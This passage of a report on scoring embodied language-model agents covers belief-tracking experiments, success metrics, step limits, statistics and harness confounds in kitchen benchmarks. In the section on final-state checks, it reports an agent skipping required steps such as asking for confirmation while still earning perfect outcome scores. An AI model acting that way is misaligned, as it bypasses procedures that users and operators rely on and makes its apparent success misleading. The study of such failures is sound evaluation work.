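Without notes, the models chose correctly 67.7%, 85.3% and 85.3% of the time. Notes containing their own predictions changed these figures by at most 1.2 percentage points. Notes containing the true next observations raised them by 8 to 11 points, and notes that matched true observations to the wrong actions lowered them by about 11. So the models used the notes, but their own predictions added no useful information beyond what they had already taken into account.

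Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that could not succeed, compared with 25% for Qwen and 27% for Gemma. Llama gained 5 points when it received Qwen's predictions instead of its own, which suggests that it lacked knowledge of the preconditions.

For the two larger models, most of the benefit of true observations came from information that no agent in their position could have had. On the 572 decisions where the best action was to visit or open somewhere new, the true observation raised accuracy by about 20 points. The overall gains imply that accuracy on the other 1,018 decisions rose by about 1 point for Qwen, 2 for Gemma and 6 for Llama. If the standard is a planner that is given the mug's location, a sensible search of the wrong cupboard counts as an error. Researchers who use such a planner should therefore report these two kinds of decision separately.

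#### Full episodes

The result changed when Chen and Chen ran Qwen and Gemma through full episodes of up to 40 steps. The table shows the percentage of 134 unfamiliar games that the models completed.

| Note attached to each action | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| What the agent last saw there | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| The model's own prediction | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| The true next observation | 88.8 | 77.6 |
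| The model's predictions, attached to the wrong actions | 76.1 | not tested |

Qwen's own predictions now helped as much as the truth, although they were not especially accurate. When Qwen went to a new place because it had predicted that the target was there, it was right 32% of the time. Without predictions, first visits found the target about half as often. The share of Qwen's moves that revisited a place also fell, from 39% to 32%, and the average episode shortened from 17.3 steps to 13.7.

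The note about what the agent last saw recovered 6 of the 9 points for Qwen, although it contained no prediction and only repeated information from the history that the model could already read. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by reminding the agent of what it already knew when it had to choose. The Qwen results support this fairly well, although the episodes used only one random seed and the 3-point gap between the two notes amounts to four games.

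Gemma's results fit this pattern less well. The reminder added only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Gemma completed 77.6% of the games when it took its first choice of action without rating alternatives. Rating them lowered its success to 70.9%, and adding its own predictions only brought it back to about the original level. The 6-point gain from predictions would look like an improvement in the agent without the first-choice baseline.

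A household test could use the same kind of reminder to distinguish forgetting from failing to use information in the log. Before the agent chooses between the cupboard and the dishwasher, the harness reminds it what it last saw in each, using only the agent's own log. If the agent now goes to the dishwasher, it already had the information but had not used it. If it still goes to the cupboard, the researcher can next try giving it the exact belief, and then try the classical planner.

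## Scoring task success

Suppose an agent has to put a particular cup in the cupboard and leave the cupboard closed. It puts the right cup inside but leaves the door open. Depending on the measure, this attempt could score anything from 0 to 100%.

### Five measures and one cup

- Action overlap compares the types of action the agent took with those in a reference run. A common version, F1, is twice the number of matching actions divided by the total number of actions in both runs.
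- State overlap is the share of facts in the final hidden state that match the end of the reference run.
- The condition score is the share of the task's required conditions that are met.
- Strict success is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- Action validity is the share of attempted actions that the simulator accepts.

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues used this cup task to explain their scoring. The table extends their example, assuming that the cup starts on the counter, the cupboard starts closed, and the hidden state holds 40 facts. The reference run has six actions: go to the counter, take the cup, go to the cupboard, open it, put the cup in, and close it.

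| Result | Action overlap | State overlap | Condition score | Strict success | Action validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cup inside, door closed | 1.00 | 100% | 1.0 | 1 | 100% |
| Right cup inside, door open | 0.91 | 97.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong cup inside, door closed | 1.00 | 95% | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Nothing attempted | 0 | 97.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that fetches the wrong cup can still get a perfect action-overlap score, because the metric compares types of action, not objects. The metric also penalizes harmless detours. An agent that opens the cupboard first and then fetches the right cup takes seven actions, so it scores 12/13, or 0.92, although it completes the task. In the May version of *Ego2World*, Cheng and colleagues found the highest overlap (0.86) for a classical planner that completed 40 of 47 tasks, while a language model with simple feedback had an overlap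 of 0.77 and completed 44.

The condition score has a different weakness because it gives credit for conditions that were already met at the start. The agent that did nothing gets 0.5 because the door was already closed. Checking that a task fails in its starting state doesn't prevent this, since one unmet condition is enough for the task to fail. A report should therefore give the condition score of the untouched kitchen next to the agent's.

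An agent can keep its action validity high by attempting little. In May, a model that wrote its whole plan in advance had the highest share of accepted actions of the three compared (83%) but the lowest task success (43%). The ranking by validity also depends on how the scores are averaged. In October, GPT-5.5 had the highest validity (59.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was third when each task counted equally. When each attempted action counted equally, Sonnet 4.6 was first with 65.5%, and GPT-5.5 had 65.1%.

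Strict success is harder to achieve when a task has more conditions. Ego2World's final-state tasks have between one and 29 conditions, with a median of two. If an agent meets each condition 90% of the time, independently, it completes 81% of tasks with two conditions but only 5% of tasks with 29. Its condition score would average 90% in both cases.

The two measures also differ widely in practice. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes two scenes in which agents had to put away cosmetics. Averaged over 15 models and seven test conditions, strict success was 4.8% in both scenes, while agents made 47% and 53% of the required progress. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), 34 of 100 household activities had a condition score of at least 0.8, but five of those 34 ended in full success at most 40% of the time.

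### Facts that never change

The agent that did nothing scored 97.5% on state overlap, because 39 of the 40 facts were supposed to stay the same. With 400 facts and one to change, the same agent would have scored 99.75%. The agent that moved the wrong cup scored lower than the idle one, since it left one fact uncorrected and made another wrong.

The formula that Cheng and colleagues printed in May avoids this by counting only the facts that the reference run changed:

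state overlap = changed facts with the right final value ÷ all facts the reference run changed

An agent that leaves the kitchen untouched now scores zero. But the score counts only facts that differ between the start and end of the reference run. The cupboard was closed at both points, so the agent that left it open still scores 100%. Spilling the milk would not lower the score either.

Some of the published scores don't seem to follow this formula. The memory agent's state overlap is 0.35 in one of the May tables and 0.93 in another, though both scores are probably from the same run. Counting unchanged facts in the higher score would explain the difference. If 11% of facts were supposed to change, and the agent got 35% of those right and left everything else alone, its overlap would be 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.35, or 0.93.

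The higher version hardly distinguishes good agents from bad ones. An agent without memory also scored 0.93, although it completed ten fewer tasks, and the model that planned everything in advance scored 0.99. Cheng and colleagues warn that unchanged facts can inflate the measure and treat it as secondary.

In May, the memory agent passed 42 of 47 tasks with only about a third of the expected changes in place, and a planner that filled in fixed templates passed 43 with about a quarter (0.24). An agent could evidently pass many tasks without making most of the changes that the recorded cook had made. A task counted as a success once the hidden state met its goal condition. Many of the cook's changes may have been irrelevant to that condition, or the condition may have required too little.

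### The same six models in May and October

Cheng and colleagues compared six planning models in each version of the paper, keeping the rest of the harness the same within each comparison.

| Planner | May: tasks finished, of 299 | May: success on those | October: runs finished, of 105 | October: strict success, of 105 | October: strict success, of 34 final-state tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
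| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 171 | 95.3% | 69 | 7 (6.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 171 | 89.5% | 59 | 6 (5.7%) | 5 (14.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 171 | 90.1% | 49 | 6 (5.7%) | 5 (14.7%) |
| Qwen-Plus | 140 | 84.3% | 44 | 6 (5.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 117 | 96.6% | 65 | 4 (3.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| GLM-5 | 183 | 77.3% | 56 | 4 (3.8%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The May percentages exclude unfinished tasks, which made up 39% to 61% of the total, depending on the planner. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest success rate but had finished the fewest tasks. If every planner's unfinished tasks counted as failures, DeepSeek's 113 successes out of 299 tasks would give it 38%, the lowest of the six planners, and Gemini would lead with 55%. If DeepSeek had instead succeeded at all its unfinished tasks, it would have scored 99%. Cheng and colleagues report the share of tasks each planner finished and advise against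 reading the table as a single ranking.

The October evaluation used a list of 105 tasks fixed in advance and counted every unfinished run as a failure. Counting unfinished runs this way explains only part of the drop from May. Under the same rule, the May scores are still 38% to 55%. Excluding unfinished runs from the October results raises those scores only to between 6% and 14%.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the tasks, the conditions or the agents, and the conditions are the most likely cause. The May goals seem to have been lenient, since agents passed most of the 47 tasks without making most of the expected changes. In October, Cheng and colleagues reviewed each task's conditions and froze them before running any planner. Action validity was in a similar range both times (50% to 72% in May, 51% to 59% in October), which suggests that the agents behaved much as before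 and the standard became stricter.

But subtracting one score from the other would not measure the effect of the new standard, because other conditions also changed. The May tasks came from seven scenes, and the October tasks came from the first 18 episodes in four scenes. The repair system and belief store also changed. Gemini's interface required extended reasoning in May, whereas all six models ran with optional reasoning switched off in October. Scoring the same recorded runs under both standards would isolate the effect of the new one.

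The low October scores also don't show how well today's best agents could do in these kitchens, because stronger models have come out since and reasoning might have helped even the six models tested.

### Final states and required events

Some tasks, such as tasting the soup, change nothing in a record of locations, cleanliness and contents. For the 71 of 105 tasks where the final state was not enough to judge success, Cheng and colleagues required particular events instead.

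One such condition requires the simulator to have accepted at least one juicing, extracting, squeezing or pressing action that involves an orange half and the juicer cone. This list limits the agent's choices, so an agent that crushed the orange would get no credit even if the simulator accepted the action.

The planners met an average of 2% to 6% of the required conditions on event tasks, compared with 18% to 26% on final-state tasks. The last two columns of the table imply that no planner fully completed more than one of the 71 event tasks. The overall score depends heavily on the mix of task types. With 71 final-state tasks and 34 event tasks, Gemini would have scored about 12% instead of 6.7% at the same success rates. The event tasks may have been harder, or their conditions may have tied the agent too closely to what the cook did. Having people read a sample of failed runs would help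 distinguish these explanations.

Final-state checks can miss bad conduct. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, with perfect outcome scores. In 48 of them, the agent had failed to follow a required procedure, such as asking for confirmation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Final-state checks can also reward inaction. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because the correct response to some requests was to refuse them, which leaves the state unchanged.

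Scoring by events can also overstate success. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes eight episodes in which a simulated body had to sit down on a target. Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 cm and performed a sitting action in seven of them, but never ended up successfully seated. A test that required only the approach and the action would have recorded seven successes.

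A test can combine the two kinds of condition, as long as it specifies when each one must hold. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) describes an evaluator that permanently records a behaviour such as waving, but records a regression if the agent undoes a state it had achieved. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) also requires subgoals to be completed in a set order, for tasks that the agent has to interrupt and resume. If the instruction in the cup task concerns the final state, an agent that puts the cup away and later takes it out again should fail. *EmbodiExp* (2026) applies this rule by scoring the state of the world at the end of the episode.

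### Missing evidence and unfinished runs

A condition can be true, false or unknown. If the simulator's record has no location for the cup, Cheng and colleagues treat the condition "cup in cupboard" as unknown and give no credit for it. If the door is closed, the agent still gets 0.5 on conditions but fails the task. This rule prevents an agent from passing because of a gap in the record, but a fault in the simulator can also lower the agent's score. Counting the unknown conditions separately would show how often this could have happened.

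Unfinished runs lose even more. Cheng and colleagues give them a condition score of zero without checking the kitchen, so an agent that had put the cup away and shut the door would get nothing if it then got stuck on some unnecessary action. Finishing, for its part, means only that the agent had no planned actions left. The 630 October runs, 105 for each of six planners, divide as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
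|---|---|
| Unfinished | 288 |
| Finished, no condition met | 231 |
| Finished, some conditions met | 78 |
| Finished, all conditions met | 33 |

Scoring unfinished runs as zero changes the order of the planners. Gemini had the highest average condition score (12.3%) and Qwen-Plus was fifth (9.3%). Among finished runs only, Qwen-Plus was first with 22% and Gemini was fourth with 19%. Neither order is clearly right, because the runs that Qwen-Plus finished may have been on easier tasks. Evaluating the state of the kitchen when each run stopped would avoid the problem.

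Evaluations differ in how they score runs that end abnormally. *When Agents Fail* (2026) counts a correct result as a success even if the program running the agent later exits abnormally, but it does not count the run as clean. When records are missing, a researcher can check whether they could change the conclusion. In the robot-handling tasks of *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, OpenAI's Astra had 76 successes and Anthropic's Fable had 45, with nine of Fable's records missing. Even if all nine had been successes, Fable would have had only 54.

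### Step limits

An agent that would have succeeded on step 31 fails if the limit is 30. AsgardBench, as Tupini and colleagues describe it, bases its limits on the length of a known solution. The soft limit is 1.5 times that length, with a minimum of 15 steps, and the hard limit is twice that length, with a minimum of 20. Past the soft limit, an agent can continue only if it has completed a new subgoal or handled an object it had not used in the previous ten steps.

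| Known solution | Soft limit | Hard limit | Hard limit ÷ solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 15 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 12 steps | 18 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 30 steps | 45 | 60 | 2.0 |

The minimums give short tasks much more room for error. Tupini and colleagues found that longer tasks tended to have lower success rates, and having less room for error may be part of the reason. A limit set as a multiple of the known solution's length could also be too tight when the agent has to search, because the agent may open empty cupboards that a fully informed program would skip.

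An AsgardBench episode also ends after ten impossible actions in a row, or when the agent repeats an action or sequence more than eight times. Weaker models often stopped for these reasons, while stronger models' failed runs mostly reached the step limit. More steps might therefore raise the stronger models' scores and widen their lead over the weaker ones. Astra, a newer model, also used up its budget in all eleven of its failures on household tasks in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* A researcher can test whether a limit matters by setting it high and reporting the share of tasks completed by step 20, 40, 60 and so on.

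AsgardBench also stops as soon as all the goals are met, so the agent never has to recognize that it has finished. A test that ends only when the agent stops is harder, because the agent can keep acting and undo goals it has already met.

### Seven successes against six

Gemini completed seven of the 105 October tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed six. A simple way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the success rate, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

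( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

The resulting intervals are 3.3% to 13.1% for Gemini and 2.6% to 11.9% for GPT-5.5. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the usual normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred tasks. With no successes, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as though the model's true success rate were known to be exactly zero.

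The models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison is more informative than two separate intervals. The scores differ by one task. If the models disagreed only on that task, the result is no better than a coin toss as evidence of which is stronger, because one of them had to succeed on it. If the true success rates were 6.7% and 5.7%, an unpaired comparison would need about 10,000 independent tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

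#### Tasks from the same episode

The 105 tasks share only 18 episodes, so their results are not independent. The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ego2World averages 5.8 tasks per episode. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be about 2, and the 105 tasks would give about as much information as 53 independent ones.

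The effect can be much larger. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and measured how much a model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Tasks within a kitchen episode probably vary more than problems from one template. Even so, a designer who can run only 100 tasks should prefer many short episodes to a few long ones, unless the test is about memory across tasks.

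*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped and paired results. Cheng and colleagues instead used a bootstrap. They resampled whole episodes with replacement 10,000 times, recalculated the scores each time and took the middle 95%. For the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.5, this gives a range from 3.1 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 5.0 in Gemini's. The interval for strict success includes zero for all 15 pairs of planners, so the October results do not show which planner in any pair is better on that measure.

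Even these intervals may be too narrow, because a bootstrap works poorly with few groups. Qiu found that 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time when 40 coding tasks came from two software projects. The Ego2World interval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to have the same problem. It runs from 0% to 7.3%, but the model succeeded four times, so its true success rate can't be zero. The Wilson interval ignores the shared episodes and should therefore be too narrow, yet it is wider, running from 1.5% to 9.4%.

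#### Many comparisons and single runs

Cheng and colleagues also compared all 15 pairs of planners on condition score, action validity and the share of runs finished, which makes 45 comparisons. If the planners were all equally good, about two of the 45 would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Gemini's 5-point lead over GLM-5 on condition score has an interval of 0.8 to 9.7 when taken alone, and −2.3 to 12.4 when widened to allow for all 45 comparisons. Only five differences remain significant after this correction. GPT-5.5 had higher action validity than GLM-5, and the other four differences are in the share of runs finished.

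All of these intervals treat the recorded runs as fixed, but each planner attempted each task only once, and a second attempt could go differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was used. It recommends several runs per task, especially when the expected improvement is small. Coding scores may vary more or less than kitchen scores, but the best and worst planners in October were only 2.9 points apart, so running all six again could well change their order.

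## Checking what else could explain a score

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) introduces Patrol, a script with no language model that can complete all 134 of ALFWorld's games in unfamiliar rooms. Patrol visits places in a fixed order, starting where objects of the target's kind were most often found in the training games. At each stop it opens anything closed and checks only whether the target is there. When it finds the target, it runs a standard sequence of commands for that type of task. In one game, where the task was to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol checked cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found a bowl in the third and finished in ten steps. It averaged 9.7 steps per game, against a limit of 50.

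Patrol gets a perfect ALFWorld score while storing almost nothing about the house, so a perfect score requires hardly any belief tracking. A language model could also score high for other reasons.

### ALFWorld scores in 2026

Language models' scores on ALFWorld vary widely. The 97% in the table comes from *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026), and the 47.6% comes from Wang and colleagues' study of belief inertia. Most of the other scores come from *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) and *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026).

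| Agent | Published | Preparation | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol (script) | November | Search order from the training games | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | Graph memory | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | November | Trained on ALFWorld | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | May | Trained on ALFWorld | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May | Prompt only | 60.3% |
| GPT Luna | November | Prompt only | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | April | ReAct prompt | 47.6% |
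| Gemma-4-26B | October | ReAct prompt | 20.1% |

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld did far better at the game than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with only a prompt. ALFWorld is close to saturated for systems built around it, but for general-purpose models, a low score may reflect the prompt more than the model. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* tests some of today's strongest models and reports a broader planning score, covering 157 household, navigation and scientific tasks. Astra completed 80.3% of them and Fable 63.7%.

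### Five checks, in order of effort

A reader can often do the first check from the paper alone, while the last requires new tasks.

| Rival explanation | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help from the harness | The same model does much worse with a plain prompt | Remove one aid at a time | Report the score with and without each aid |
| 2. Unfamiliar command wording | Near-zero success wherever a task needs one particular command | List every command with its exact form | Correct harmless format errors and count them separately |
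| 3. Examples that match the test | The prompt contains a solved task of the same type | Swap in examples of another type | Use the same examples for every task |
| 4. Common-sense guesses about places | A script that searches likely places first does as well | Shuffle the objects | Add tasks that the script fails |
| 5. Memorised tasks | The agent finds hidden objects at once, more often than the odds allow | Run the same agent on new games | Keep the test games private |

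Unfamiliar wording can make a good tracker look bad. The other explanations mostly make a poor tracker look good.

### Two DeepSeek scores, 49 points apart

The 97% and the 47.6% both come from DeepSeek models, but little else about the two experiments matches.

| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1, compressed | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Score | 97% of 134 games | 47.6% in unfamiliar rooms, 55.7% in familiar ones |
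| What the model reads | A graph of what it has seen, its last step and loop warnings | The full log |
| List of valid actions | Part of the method's general procedure | Not given for ReAct |
| Solved examples | None from the method's memory bank | Not given for ReAct |
| Step limit | Not given for ALFWorld | Not given |

Graph-in-Graph (GiG), the method with the higher score, uses a program to turn each observation into a graph of objects and their relations and add it to what the agent has already seen. If the agent returns to an earlier state, the harness adds a warning to the prompt. The software therefore keeps track of much of what the agent would otherwise have to remember.

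The model version is unlikely to explain the gap, since V3.2 is almost a year newer than R1. R1 also got no usable score with ReAct in the same study, because it kept writing commands that the game didn't recognise.

The most useful comparison keeps the model fixed. With Qwen3-235B, Li and colleagues measured 97% for GiG and 61% for ReAct, a difference of 48 games. Two other methods that don't use GiG's graph reached 89% and 91%, so most of the improvement over ReAct didn't require the graph. The harness is probably the main cause of the gap between the DeepSeek scores too, but we can't tell from these results which part of it matters. Running V3.2 and R1 under both methods, with the same valid-action list and step limit, would show how much the model and the method each contribute.

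*HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system that automatically revises an agent's harness (its prompts and software), calls ALFWorld the most prompt-dominated benchmark in its suite. With a Claude Sonnet model, prompt changes fixed 49% of the tasks they were meant to fix, compared with 14% for a software change. Weaker models needed more software changes. The harness may matter less on other benchmarks. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional work, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice among well-built harnesses.

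### What a list of valid actions can replace

Some harnesses show the model every command the game would currently accept. In ALFWorld, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on that list only if the agent can see the bowl there. Patrol completed every game using only the list, without the observations.

Chen and Chen then tested trained agents with blank observations, with a decoy list that offered the target at every stop, and with both. The table shows the percentage of games completed.

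| Agent | Normal | Blank observations | Decoy list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, reading the list | 100 | – | 18.7 | – |
| Patrol, reading observations | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 |

The trained 7B model could finish most games with either the observations or the list. Using the list wasn't cheating, because it covered only what the agent could already see. But an agent that completes three-quarters of the games without any observations doesn't need to interpret observations to complete those games. Some of the drop may also come from unfamiliar input, since the agents never saw blank observations or decoys in training. Chen and Chen suggest training an agent on altered games as a control.

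The list also helped agents recover from errors. In another test, each attempt to handle an object had a 30% chance of failing without changing anything. Patrol's success fell to 33.6%, close to the 34% expected if a typical task needs three such actions (0.7³). Its success returned to 100% when it repeated any action that got the reply "Nothing happens". The trained 7B model immediately repeated only 13 of 403 failed actions but still completed 87.3% of games. It recovered later, when the next action it needed was missing from the list, and took 7.4 extra steps per game. Without the list, its success might have fallen much further.

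### What is left for the model in Ego2World

In the October 2026 runs, Cheng and colleagues gave all six models the same extensive help:

- The model gets an instruction for one small group of actions at a time, and never the instruction for the whole task.
- Each local view includes up to 50 hints about actions within reach.
- Before the agent picks something up, a controller can walk it to the object's remembered location.
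- The controller also decides when to request an image, which it does if the object is neither in view nor in the belief store.
- The harness maintains the store, and reminds the model of its last three failures and the last eight actions that worked in the current group.
- The simulator can supply and carry out repairs after a refused action, and the model can revise its plan up to three times per group.

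A completed task is therefore evidence that the model can turn short instructions into valid actions, name the right objects and sometimes revise a failed plan, but not that it can break down a task, decide where to look or remember what it saw. The controller's rule also accounts for much of the fall from 976 visual queries to 95 with a lasting store. If the store contains the mug's location, the controller doesn't request an image, whichever model is planning.

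Action validity mixes the contributions too. GPT-5.5's runs contained 43,981 attempted actions, including 7,663 repairs, and the simulator accepted 28,643 of the total. The share of other actions accepted was therefore between 58%, if the simulator accepted every repair, and 79%, if it rejected them all. Those other actions also include walking that the controller added.

Completion scores were low even with the help, and parts of the setup may have lowered them. The models ran without optional reasoning, and they couldn't plan ahead for the whole task because they couldn't see all of it. To find out what each aid contributes, a researcher could remove the hints, the navigation and the repairs in separate runs, then give the model the full instruction.

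### Commands the model gets wrong

With ReAct, Gemma-4-26B completed 23 of 24 tasks that required putting one object somewhere, but none of the 93 that required cleaning, heating, cooling or examining something. It could evidently find and carry objects, but each of those 93 tasks also requires a special command, such as cleaning a bowl with a sink. Failure on all of them suggests a missing or misworded command more than poor memory, although *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* does not isolate the cause. Another method raised the same model's overall score from 20.1% to 65.7%.

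Overall scores can hide this pattern. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, GPT Luna completed 87.5% of the simplest tasks and 19.0% of the cooling tasks. Breaking the score down by task type and reading a few failed logs takes little effort and is a good way to tell a wording problem from a tracking problem.

A score can also depend on how a model formats its answers. Ego2World's prompt specifies plain JSON, a standard data format, without surrounding marks. Only 3,144 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 18,520 readable answers arrived in that form. For the other 83%, the harness removed marks or added an outer wrapper without changing the actions. A stricter harness would have rejected those plans and made Gemini look like a much worse planner. Correcting the format is reasonable in a test of belief tracking, as long as the harness does it for every model.

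### Examples that match the test

ReAct's original ALFWorld prompt contains two solved examples of the same type as the test task. For instance, an agent that has to clean a bowl first reads two complete cleaning tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) changed these examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The models tested are now old.

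| Model | Both examples match | One matches | Neither matches | Both match, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 50.0 |

Success almost disappeared when neither example matched the task. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating similar examples rather than reasoning about the task. But part of the drop may have occurred simply because agents given a cleaning task had never seen how to write the cleaning command. They read two cooling examples, and the basic prompt had no separate list of commands.

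Missing commands can't fully explain the drop. Heating an object in ALFWorld involves taking it and putting it somewhere, so heating examples contain the commands for a simple placing task. GPT-3.5 Instruct still fell from 18% to 0% on placing tasks when it had only heating examples. Repeating the experiment with a full command list in every prompt would separate the effect of missing commands from other causes.

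The last column shows results when 36 names in the examples were changed, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard", while the game kept the originals. An agent that copies "cupboard" from an example gets its command rejected, even if it has correctly tracked where everything is. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly stopped succeeding, but GPT-3.5 Instruct did slightly better.

These results are from spring 2024, and newer models seem to depend less on matching examples. The ALFWorld prompt that Wang and colleagues printed for their own method has nine command templates and no solved examples, and DeepSeek V3.2 completed 49.8% of the unfamiliar games with that method. The old results are still a reason to be careful when comparing ReAct scores across papers. Rozanov and Rei reported 64% for ReAct with GPT-3.5, which is more than twice what Verma and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo and also more than the 47.6%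 for DeepSeek V3.2, a far newer model. Differences in prompts and model versions probably account for much of these gaps.

### Guesses about where things are

Patrol's search order works because ALFWorld's houses resemble one another. A language model can learn similar patterns from ordinary text, so quick searches don't show that it tracks where it has looked.

The generous step limit may matter as much as the search order. Patrol needed fewer than ten of its 50 steps on average, so a script that searched in an arbitrary order might also finish most games. Running both scripts would show how much the placement knowledge contributes. If the arbitrary-order script also reaches 90%, shuffling the objects won't make the test much harder, and the designer should lower the limit or add a task that depends on remembering where something was.

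False hints test whether an agent can abandon a wrong guess. Chen and Chen added a hint to the instructions, naming a location that did not contain the target. The trained 7B model went there first in every unfamiliar game, and its success rate fell from 91.8% to 64.9%. An agent that saw the target wasn't there and resumed its usual search would have lost only a few of its 50 steps. Many of the additional failures must therefore involve what the agent did after that first visit, so this tests belief correction better than the ordinary score does. The result also suggests that a stale entry in a belief store could cause similar failures. As with the decoys, the agent had not been trained on false hints.

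### Tasks the model may have memorised

ALFWorld's games have been public since 2020, and a model may have read solutions to them during training. Comparing scores in familiar and unfamiliar rooms is useful for a model that researchers trained on ALFWorld's training games. In Wang and colleagues' study, one version of Qwen2.5-3B completed 77.8% of games in familiar rooms and 54.4% in unfamiliar ones. But the training data of a general-purpose model such as DeepSeek V3.2 may have included both sets, so its 8-point gap is weak evidence about memorisation.

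A simple test is to count how often the agent finds an object in the first place it searches. If the object is equally likely to be in any of five places, this should happen in about 20 of 100 games, with a standard deviation of 4. If it happened in 35, that would be a strong sign that the agent already had the answer. The test works only when objects are placed arbitrarily, because an agent can also succeed on its first search through common sense, such as by looking for milk in the fridge.

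A more general test compares the public games with newly generated ones of the same types. If success fell from 90% on 134 public games to 75% on 134 new ones, the drop would be more than three times its standard error. The new games could simply be harder, but running Patrol on both sets first would show whether it needs about the same number of steps on each. The near-zero scores in the 2024 study are weak evidence that those older models had not memorised solutions. A model that knew a solution wouldn't need a matching example, unless it could recall the solution only when the prompt looked familiar.

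### Is a symbolic kitchen too clean?

An agent could pass all five checks and still be useless in a real kitchen. In a symbolic world, a cup is either in the cupboard or not, and the text always names it correctly. A real cup may be half hidden behind a pan, look like a different cup, or slip out of the robot's grip. Someone who wants to know whether a robot can tidy a kitchen may reasonably think a test without these problems leaves out most of the difficulty. Cheng and colleagues write that their results do not show that kitchen robots are ready for use.

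The usual argument for removing perception and motor control is that it makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, since a bad camera can't have caused it. That is a good reason to use the test to diagnose belief tracking, but it doesn't show that an agent with better tracking in text will finish more chores at home.

The evidence is mixed. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* tested ten models on both planning tasks and simulated robot-handling tasks. The two rankings correlate at about 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order. Astra was first in planning and third in handling, while Opus 5.5 was first in handling with 47.8% but only tied for fourth in planning. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, which could produce much of that correlation. Also, some of the planning tasks were not symbolic, and none of the handling took place in a real home. Seven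 of the eight planning tasks that all ten models solved came from a symbolic version of VirtualHome, which fits the complaint that symbolic worlds can be too easy.

Some perception errors can be simulated in text. Li and colleagues randomly added or removed objects in the observations of a cooking game. With an error every five steps, ReAct's success rate fell from 74% to 62%, while GiG's stayed at 93%. They attribute the difference to GiG's graph, which later observations can correct, whereas mistakes remain in ReAct's log. But a real camera can make the same error repeatedly. A robot that can't see a glass bowl may miss it every time it looks, so later observations won't help.

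A direct test would put the same agents in control of the same robot in real kitchens. Suppose agent A completes 80% of symbolic tasks and agent B 60%, and the robot's vision and grip are good enough for half of all tasks with either agent. If these limits are independent of planning, A should complete about 40% of the real tasks and B about 30%. A study would need roughly 350 independent tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If A's lead disappeared in a study of that size, that would strongly support the objection.

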